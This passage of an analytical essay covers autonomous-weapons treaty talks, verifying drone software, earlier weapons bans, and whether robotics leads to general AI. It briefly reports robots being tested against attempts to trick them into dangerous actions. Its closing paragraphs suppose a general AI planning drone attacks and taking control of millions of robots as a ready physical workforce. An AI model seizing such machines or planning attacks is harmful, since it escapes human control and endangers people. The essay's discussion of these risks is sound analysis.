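The committee decides by majority, and its resolutions are not binding. The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, where a single state could block a decision. RBC-Ukraine reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. The United States suggested five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

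The conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the expert group two years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, at least two years earlier than the new timetable allows.

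Over 100 states wanted a new law, and China and Ukraine were among those that supported a new protocol or said they were open to one. Russia led the opposition. *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, from the Romanian outlet Antena 3, reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia had stalled deliberately, while the American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept. But the United States also declined to commit to binding rules.

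The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument. France's two positions are compatible, because an instrument can be a political declaration or a treaty.

Supporters could try to get around the deadlock through Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol and requires a conference if a majority agrees. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations, five more than needed for a majority. However, the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, by consensus, so the same objections could return.

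The other way is to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. South Africa wants negotiations but advised against this in September because it would divide states when they need to work together. Such a treaty could be much stronger than one Russia would accept, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

### The case against a treaty

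Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that international law already applies fully to these weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He said each state should decide how its people control autonomous weapons, and that the weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm. His claim about reducing harm resembles Ronald Arkin's argument that robots could eventually be better than people at sparing civilians. That benefit depends on the machines being reliable, and the drafters dropped the requirement for reliability.

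India argued that states "inhabit different security realities". A country with hostile neighbours may need weapons that a safer country can easily give up. India also objected to stigmatising a technology with civilian uses, and wanted the rules to keep pace with technical change. A detailed ban written in 2027 might be outdated by 2035.

The American delegation said that the experts needed more time, partly to agree on how existing law applies and when a modified weapon requires a new legal review. It proposed that governments voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law. This could improve practice among armies that already want to obey the law but would do little to restrain other armies.

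Singapore gave the clearest statement of the practical objection to a binding treaty. It called such a treaty the "gold standard" but said that a premature one would not deserve that description. The treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states that can build and use autonomous weapons did not join. Worse, states that joined and complied might face enemies that had neither joined nor complied.

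Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups replied before the conference that waiting is also risky, because these weapons could become entrenched in military practice. Austria argued that without common rules, each government will interpret the law in its own way. The war in Ukraine supports the warning about entrenchment, because armies there have already organised units, factories and training around drones that are becoming more autonomous, and would find a ban far harder to accept now than in 2014.

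### Checking what the software does

A treaty is easier to accept if each side can tell whether the other is obeying it. A drone's software can change without leaving any mark on the machine, so inspectors may learn only what the drone could do on the day they checked it.

Suppose that one in 20 drones in a large fleet has forbidden software, and inspectors test 60 chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one is

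1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Inspections would be good enough for missiles, which an army cannot replace quickly, but technicians could remove forbidden software before an inspection and put it back afterwards.

One solution, suggested by Russell, is to build remotely piloted weapons with no connection between the onboard processors and the firing circuit, which would make them much harder to convert to autonomous use. An inspector could check the wiring. This would work better for drones that drop bombs or fire missiles than for drones that explode on impact, because a drone of the second kind only needs its processor to steer it into the target.

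*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, 2013) proposes keeping a sealed record of every attack. The army would store the video and the operator's commands in a file, calculate a short code from it, and give the code to a treaty organisation. The code would reveal nothing about the file's contents, but any later change to the file would change the code. If someone alleged a violation, the army would hand over the file and investigators would check that it matched the code.

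This would prove that nobody had altered the record afterwards, but not that the operator had thought about the target before approving it or that the army had recorded every attack. It would also require governments under suspicion to reveal sensitive files. Turkey said for the record in September that nothing in the experts' report should require a state to share source code or training data, and most other arms producers would probably object too.

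### Landmines, blinding lasers and chemical weapons

Earlier bans show how much depends on verification, and what else can make a ban hold:

| Weapon and date of treaty | How states check compliance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Inspectors visit stores and factories | Members destroyed the stocks they declared, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No inspections | No army is known to have used them on a large scale |
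| Anti-personnel landmines, 1997 | Members report on their own stocks | Most countries joined, but five left in 2025 and 2026 |

The ban on blinding lasers held without inspectors because armies gave up very little. It covers only weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. It also came before any army depended on blinding lasers, although a Chinese company was offering one for sale in 1995. Autonomous weapons are far more useful, and the experts deliberately left designers' intentions out of their description of these weapons.

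Chemical weapons had killed tens of thousands of soldiers, so their ban needed stronger support. Inspectors can take samples, and a factory needs particular ingredients to make nerve agent. Syria's government still used chemical weapons, but inspection allowed investigators to show that it had used them. Investigators could not tell from a drone's wreckage whether it had been running forbidden software.

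The landmine treaty is the closest comparison. A mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, because a person lays it and the victim sets it off. The treaty defines it as a device that explodes through the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and the ICRC used the same words in its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Russia, China and the United States never joined the treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew after Russia invaded Ukraine. They left because they no longer felt safe without a weapon that Russia, which was never bound by the treaty, could use against them. This is the danger Singapore described.

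But the treaty also changed the behaviour of countries outside it. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and the United States, which had stopped exporting them in 1992, made its first major exception in 2024, for Ukraine. A ban on selling autonomous weapons could have a similar effect, and it would be easier to enforce than a ban on using them. Sales leave evidence, such as contracts and deliveries, and to attract customers, manufacturers have to advertise what their drones can do, as STM did with the Kargu. A seller could evade the ban by delivering a drone without its autonomous mode and sending the software later. But an armed group would still need a supplier willing to take that risk or engineers who could write the software.

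## Whether robotics leads to general AI

Agreements on robotic weapons take years to negotiate, and general AI could arrive before they take effect. If robotics itself leads to general AI, governments and companies that build robots are bringing it closer, whether they mean to or not. The idea that the two fields are connected covers four different claims:

- General intelligence needs a body, so nobody can build general AI without building capable robots first.
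- A body is unnecessary, but robots speed up general AI by supplying data or attracting investment.
- General AI produces capable robots, because a machine that can do most cognitive work can also control other machines.
- Robotics and general AI advance mostly separately, so progress in one says little about the other.

Robotics speeds up the development of general AI only if intelligence needs a body or if robots supply something AI developers lack. If general AI is instead what makes robots capable, limits on robots would do little to delay general AI.

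### The argument that intelligence needs a body

In *Intelligent Machinery*, written in 1948, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that the sure way to make a thinking machine was to replace every part of a man with machinery. The machine would then roam the countryside and learn for itself, putting ordinary citizens at serious risk. Turing thought this was too hard for the technology of the day and proposed starting with fields such as games, languages and mathematics, which a machine could attempt with little or no body.

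Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that AI researchers had been wrong to start with reasoning. They usually gave a program a simplified description of the world to reason about. Brooks thought this skipped the hard part, which was producing such a description from raw sensor signals. He instead built robots from layers of simple behaviour, with no central model of the world. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places.

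Brooks also argued from evolution that sensing and moving are the hard parts of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can sense and move. Life took roughly three billion years to get from single cells to insects and fish, while people have had writing for only about 5,000 years. But what was hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers, who can start from the enormous amount of text that people have already written.

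The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a related observation, now called Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined our senses and muscles for so long that we use them without effort, whereas abstract thought is recent and feels difficult. If anything, the paradox suggests that reasoning and physical skill can advance separately, because a machine can be far ahead in one and far behind in the other. It does not imply that intelligence needs a body.

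Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, holds a weaker view than Brooks did in 1991. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine must learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, so that it can predict the results of an action before taking it. He has supported this with an estimate of how much a four-year-old has seen:

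16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes a second ≈ 1.2×10¹⁴ bytes.

LeCun estimates that this is about as much data as developers use to train a large language model on text. But a byte of vision usually contains much less new information than a byte of text, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical. The comparison may therefore make text look like a smaller part of what there is to learn than it is. People born blind also develop normal intelligence, although they still learn from touch and movement.

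According to LeCun's argument, AI needs data about the physical world, but a camera can supply that without a robot. When he was at Meta, he and his colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 (2025), a model designed to understand the physical world, on more than a million hours of internet video. After they added less than 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could plan simple pick-and-place movements for robot arms in laboratories it had not seen before.

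### What a model without a body can do

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that painted with a robot arm, is a good test of the claim that intelligence needs a body. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, it scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 percent when Epoch introduced that tier in July 2025.

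Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to Brooks's argument. The test is a set of simple computer games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people can solve all the games, and the best AI model in March 2026 scored about 0.5 percent. In September Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. A machine can therefore learn from the consequences of its actions without a body.

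These tests leave out most of what makes the physical world difficult. The games pause until the player moves, so they do not test whether a model can react in time to something like a falling cup. Neither test involves weight or friction, and mistakes do not break anything. They also cover only a small part of the cognitive work that people do, and high scores do not show that a model could do most of that work at a competitive cost.

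Astra's results show that a machine can do without a body of its own, but not that intelligence could develop if no one had ever had contact with the physical world. The people who wrote Astra's training text had bodies. The results still undermine the claim that robotics must come first, because AI developers can use what people have written about the world instead of sending a robot to explore it.

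Brooks now concedes much of this. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he writes that language models worked far better than anyone expected without the grounding in real experience that researchers had thought necessary. He still holds the narrower view that physical skill requires physical experience. The range of abilities that might need a body has shrunk quickly, though a defender of his older view could reasonably reply that Astra is not general yet and that whatever it lacks may turn out to need one.

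### How developers turn a web-trained model into a robot controller

The vision-language-action models that control many new robots show how general AI contributes to robotics. Google DeepMind's RT-2, the model for which researchers coined the term, is the simplest example. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, describe how they built it:

1. They started with a vision-language model, which had learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them.
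2. They turned robot movements into text. Three numbers give the change in the gripper's position, three its rotation and one how far it opens, and another tells the robot to stop. They divided the range of each movement into 256 steps, so a short string of whole numbers describes any action.
3. They took demonstrations that 13 robots had recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen, each labelled with an instruction such as picking up a can.
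4. They showed the model a camera image, asked what the robot should do to carry out the instruction, and trained it to answer with the right string of numbers.
5. They kept mixing in the original web data, so that the model would not forget what it had learned from it.

When the robot is running, its software converts the numbers into a movement, takes a new picture and queries the model again. If the gripper could move up to 10 centimetres either way along an axis, each of the 256 steps would be about 0.8 millimetres. The largest version of RT-2 was too big for the robot's own computer, so it ran on remote servers and produced only one to three actions a second.

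Newer models control robots more smoothly. Physical Intelligence first trained its model *π0.5* (2025) on movements written as text, much as RT-2 was. It then added a component that produces continuous movements, and the finished model sends the robot 50 commands a second. Given a broad instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the model writes a smaller task, such as "pick up the pillow", and then generates the movements for it.

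### What robots lose without web data

Brohan and colleagues tested how much web training helped RT-2, using a version with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). On tasks with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, the model succeeded 9 percent of the time when they trained it on robot data alone. It succeeded 42 percent of the time when they started from a web-trained model and then trained it on robot data, and 44 percent when they also included web data in that second stage.

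This comparison exaggerates the benefit of web training, because a network that large learns badly from a small amount of robot data. An older controller with only 35 million parameters, trained on the same demonstrations, did about as well as the main versions of RT-2 on familiar tasks and about half as well in unfamiliar settings. Web training therefore seems to have roughly doubled the success rate in unfamiliar settings rather than multiplied it by five.

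Web training also did not teach the robot any new movements, such as wringing out a cloth. No demonstration had included the instruction to put a can on a picture of a heart, but RT-2 managed it because it could already move a can and had learned from the web what a heart looks like.

Later experiments confirm that starting from a web-trained model helps. *StarVLA-α* (2026) kept the robot training the same and changed only the starting point. A network that started with random numbers did substantially worse on every test than a web-trained one, and stronger web-trained models generally led to better results.

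But a model that is better at general tasks does not always make a better robot controller. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, converted nine vision-language models into controllers in the same way and tested them in three simulated environments. The results for three of the models show how much depends on the test:

| Model | Parameters | Calvin: average tasks completed in a row, out of five | Simpler: success rate | Libero: success rate |
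|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.1 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.1 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.1 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Of the nine models, the largest did well on Calvin but did worst on Simpler, where the smallest did best. Across all nine, scores on general question-answering tests predicted success on Calvin but not on the other two robotics benchmarks.

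Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to vision. A model may need to know only that a cup is blue and on the table to answer a question about it, but a robot needs the exact position of the handle to pick it up. When the researchers kept the visual part of one model fixed during robot training, the number of tasks the model completed in a row fell from 3.5 to 0.5 on average. In another experiment, they trained a model's visual part on recordings of real robot movements before fixing it, and the model's success rate on the Simpler benchmark rose from 27.6 to 45.7 percent.

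In tests by Zhang and colleagues, training a model to answer questions about physical scenes did not improve its control of a robot. One model became about 20 percent better at pointing to places in a picture but no better at controlling a robot. *Vlaser* (2025) reports a similar gap between reasoning scores and robot performance. But *MultihopSpatial* (2026), which used the same method as Zhang and colleagues to convert models for robot control, found that training on harder questions about where objects are did help. The type of question may therefore matter. All these results come from simulations.

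Physical Intelligence tested *π0.5* on real robots. It trained a version without web data in the training mixture, although this version still started from a web-trained model. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to chores in mock homes, such as putting dishes in the sink, but the robots did significantly worse with kinds of object they had never handled and at working out which step of a chore to do next. Leaving out data from other types of robot did reduce performance on the chores.

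Physical Intelligence also had GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, choose the steps while *π0.5* controlled the movements. This did worse than every other arrangement the company tried. GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than *π0.5*, but it had not been trained on what this robot could do. The result shows that general knowledge does not automatically produce good instructions for a robot, but it is little guide to how well current models would plan, because they are much stronger than GPT-4.

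General AI also helps robots in ways such experiments do not measure. Google DeepMind used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to create thousands of simulations from real camera data and trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 on them, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* (November 2026), which relays a report by Ars Technica. DeepMind says that with Argon in the system, robots stayed safe in 98.8 percent of attempts to trick them into dangerous actions. A better general model may therefore make robots both more skilful and harder to misuse.

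### Whether robot data improves general AI

Robotics could contribute to general AI if training on robot data made language models better at mathematics, programming or planning. This is plausible because a robot records both its commands and their results, while a video shows what happened but usually not what the person was trying to do. A model trained on many robot records might therefore learn cause and effect better.

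So far, developers have mostly tried to stop robot training from erasing some of a model's general knowledge. This can happen because the training changes the parameters that store that knowledge. In *PaLM-E* (2023), Google researchers reported that a 12-billion-parameter model lost 87 percent of its performance at generating language after training that included images and robot data. A version with 562 billion parameters lost only about 4 percent. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes the common remedy of mixing general images and text into the robot training. These make up 3.4 percent of Qwen-VLA's training data.

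*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that erasing a model's general knowledge also makes it worse at controlling a robot. Controllers did better when the researchers adjusted the web-trained model slightly than when they let training change all of it. Robot data improved control further, but only when it added to what the model already knew.

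*Embodied-R1.5* (2026) comes closest to showing a benefit outside robotics. It trained a general model on physical reasoning and then gave it seven standard vision tests. The model's scores barely fell overall but rose on two tests that include science and university-level questions. The paper does not show that recordings of robot movements caused the improvement, which may have come from extra practice at answering questions about pictures.

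A fair test would train two copies of the same model for equally long, one on robot recordings and the other on ordinary video, then compare them on tasks unrelated to robots. Without such a result, there is no good evidence that robot data brings general AI closer.

Robots could still help bring about general AI indirectly, by making more computer chips. Cotra says AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and expects strong pressure to automate the physical work that limits production. Lee doubts that labour limits production. He thinks chip factories have probably automated most routine tasks already, and need people mainly for repairs and for knowledge that nobody has written down. If he is right, robots without general intelligence would add few chips, because they are worst at repairing unfamiliar faults.

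Investment in robotics could speed up or slow down the development of general AI. It funds research on neural networks that other developers can use, but robot companies also compete with AI laboratories for engineers and chips, and they spend much of their money on motors, factories and repairs.

### How much more data robots need

Language models improved predictably as developers trained them on more data, and several groups say that robots do too. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) reports that robots' performance in new places improved roughly as a power law as the variety of places and objects in their training grew, and that this variety mattered far more than the number of demonstrations. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI claimed, based on its own measurements and data, that a similar law holds for its model GEN-0, which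 it had trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects.

A power law means that each tenfold increase in data reduces the error by the same proportion:

error = k ÷ D^α,

where D is the amount of data, and k and α are numbers that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose α is 0.3, so that ten times as much data halves the error. A robot that fails half the time would then need about 460,000 times as much data to fail only 1 percent of the time. If it started with 400 hours, it would need more than 180 million, which 10,000 robots working around the clock would take about two years to record. The exponent here is only an example, and a slightly larger one would reduce the amount of data enormously.

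Physical Intelligence trained versions of *π0.5* on the same amount of data from between 3 and 104 locations. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved with the number of locations. With 104, the model performed about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. Robots can therefore learn to cope with new homes without training in each one, at least for simple chores.

Videos of people could reduce the need for robot recordings. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that such videos helped only after a model had trained on enough different robots, scenes and tasks. The videos then nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in them. If this continues, early robot data will be more useful than its quantity suggests, because it lets developers use a much larger supply of video.

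These laws measure how reliably a robot does physical tasks, and they don't predict when it will become generally intelligent. A robot could become excellent at housework without being able to do its owner's accounts. Results also depend heavily on the test. The model in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) succeeded 92.5 percent of the time on one set of simulated tasks and 7.6 percent on another.

### The dispute over dexterity

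Binder argues that general AI would solve robotics almost as a by-product. An AI that could do every remote job would have to master spatial reasoning, physical prediction and control in real time, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require them. To do physical work, it would then need only a machine to control. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have performed surgery the same way, so skilled physical work does not require human hands. Binder concludes that poor control, rather than poor hardware, has held robots back.

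Brooks had in effect answered this argument in an essay 11 months earlier. He argues that AI succeeded with speech, pictures and text because people had already invented ways to record and transmit them. Long before anyone trained a neural network on speech, engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has done the same for touch. Most companies train humanoids on video or on demonstrations by remote operators, who feel little of what the robot touches.

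Touch is a complicated sense. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled several attempts and took four times as long.

That experiment supports Binder's view as well as Brooks's. The woman still lit the match, because she could see what had gone wrong and try again. A robot with general intelligence might also make up for poor touch by working slowly and correcting its mistakes. But only the woman's fingertips were numb, and she could still feel the forces in the rest of her hand and arm, which is more information than many robots would have.

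Binder's example has a similar weakness. He points out that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. But the user opens the hook by pulling a cable and can feel the cable's tension. A robot would need force sensors to get that information and training to use it.

The two arguments are compatible if general AI can operate a robot about as well as a skilled person can by remote control. That would be enough for many jobs, including some kinds of surgery, but not for work that people can do only with their own hands. Binder expects factories to redesign such work for robots, and Lee similarly suggests giving machines bigger knobs. Such redesign is easier in a new factory than in an old house.

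Better sensors may also help. Clara Collier of Asterisk, who moderated the discussion between Cotra and Lee, mentioned the argument that robots need not copy human touch. A self-driving car uses radar and laser scanners to make up for the limits of its cameras, and a robot hand could likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared ones. Software can also compensate for simple hardware. Denain and Rivière note that Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with basic grippers.

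Forecasts for humanoid robots differ widely. Scientific American reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were a few years away, while Brooks said that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Both have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to robot makers and Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for customers and investment.

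Progress since then has been faster than Brooks's argument suggests. When DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) still described dexterity as lagging. The model's successor appeared in November. According to UA.News, a humanoid with five-fingered hands used it to tie a bow, and humanoids assembled car parts at several Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96 percent success rate.

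These are the company's own figures, and they do not show that the work was profitable. At a 96 percent success rate, a robot that handled 1,000 parts a day would fail 40 times a day. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said the remaining 4 percent would be difficult to eliminate. A robot with general intelligence would need both high accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many, but Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said developers have to choose between them.

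### A long stage or a short one

Robotics currently benefits much more from general AI than the reverse. Robot controllers depend on models trained on web data, while language models have become very good at mathematics without robots. Robots' physical skills still advance partly independently of general AI, because they require data that the web does not contain. A ban on household robots would therefore probably not delay general AI much, and a pause in developing general models would slow robotics without stopping it.

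How long robots remain without general intelligence depends mostly on research outside robotics, so a slowdown in robotics would not necessarily prolong this period. Binder writes that nobody knows whether general AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The period could therefore last only a few years or more than two decades.

It would also end at different times for different machines. If general AI arrived in 2030 and Brooks's forecast were right, humanoids with even minimal dexterity would still be at least five years from being profitable. Drones need no dexterity, so a general AI could start planning attacks with existing ones almost immediately. It could choose the targets and routes beforehand and leave the flying to simpler software, so it would not have to run on the drones themselves.

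If general AI did not arrive until 2050, robots would have had another 24 years to improve using the data they collect. By then, factories, armies and homes might contain many millions of dexterous machines with limited understanding. If general AI could take control of them, it would already have a physical workforce.
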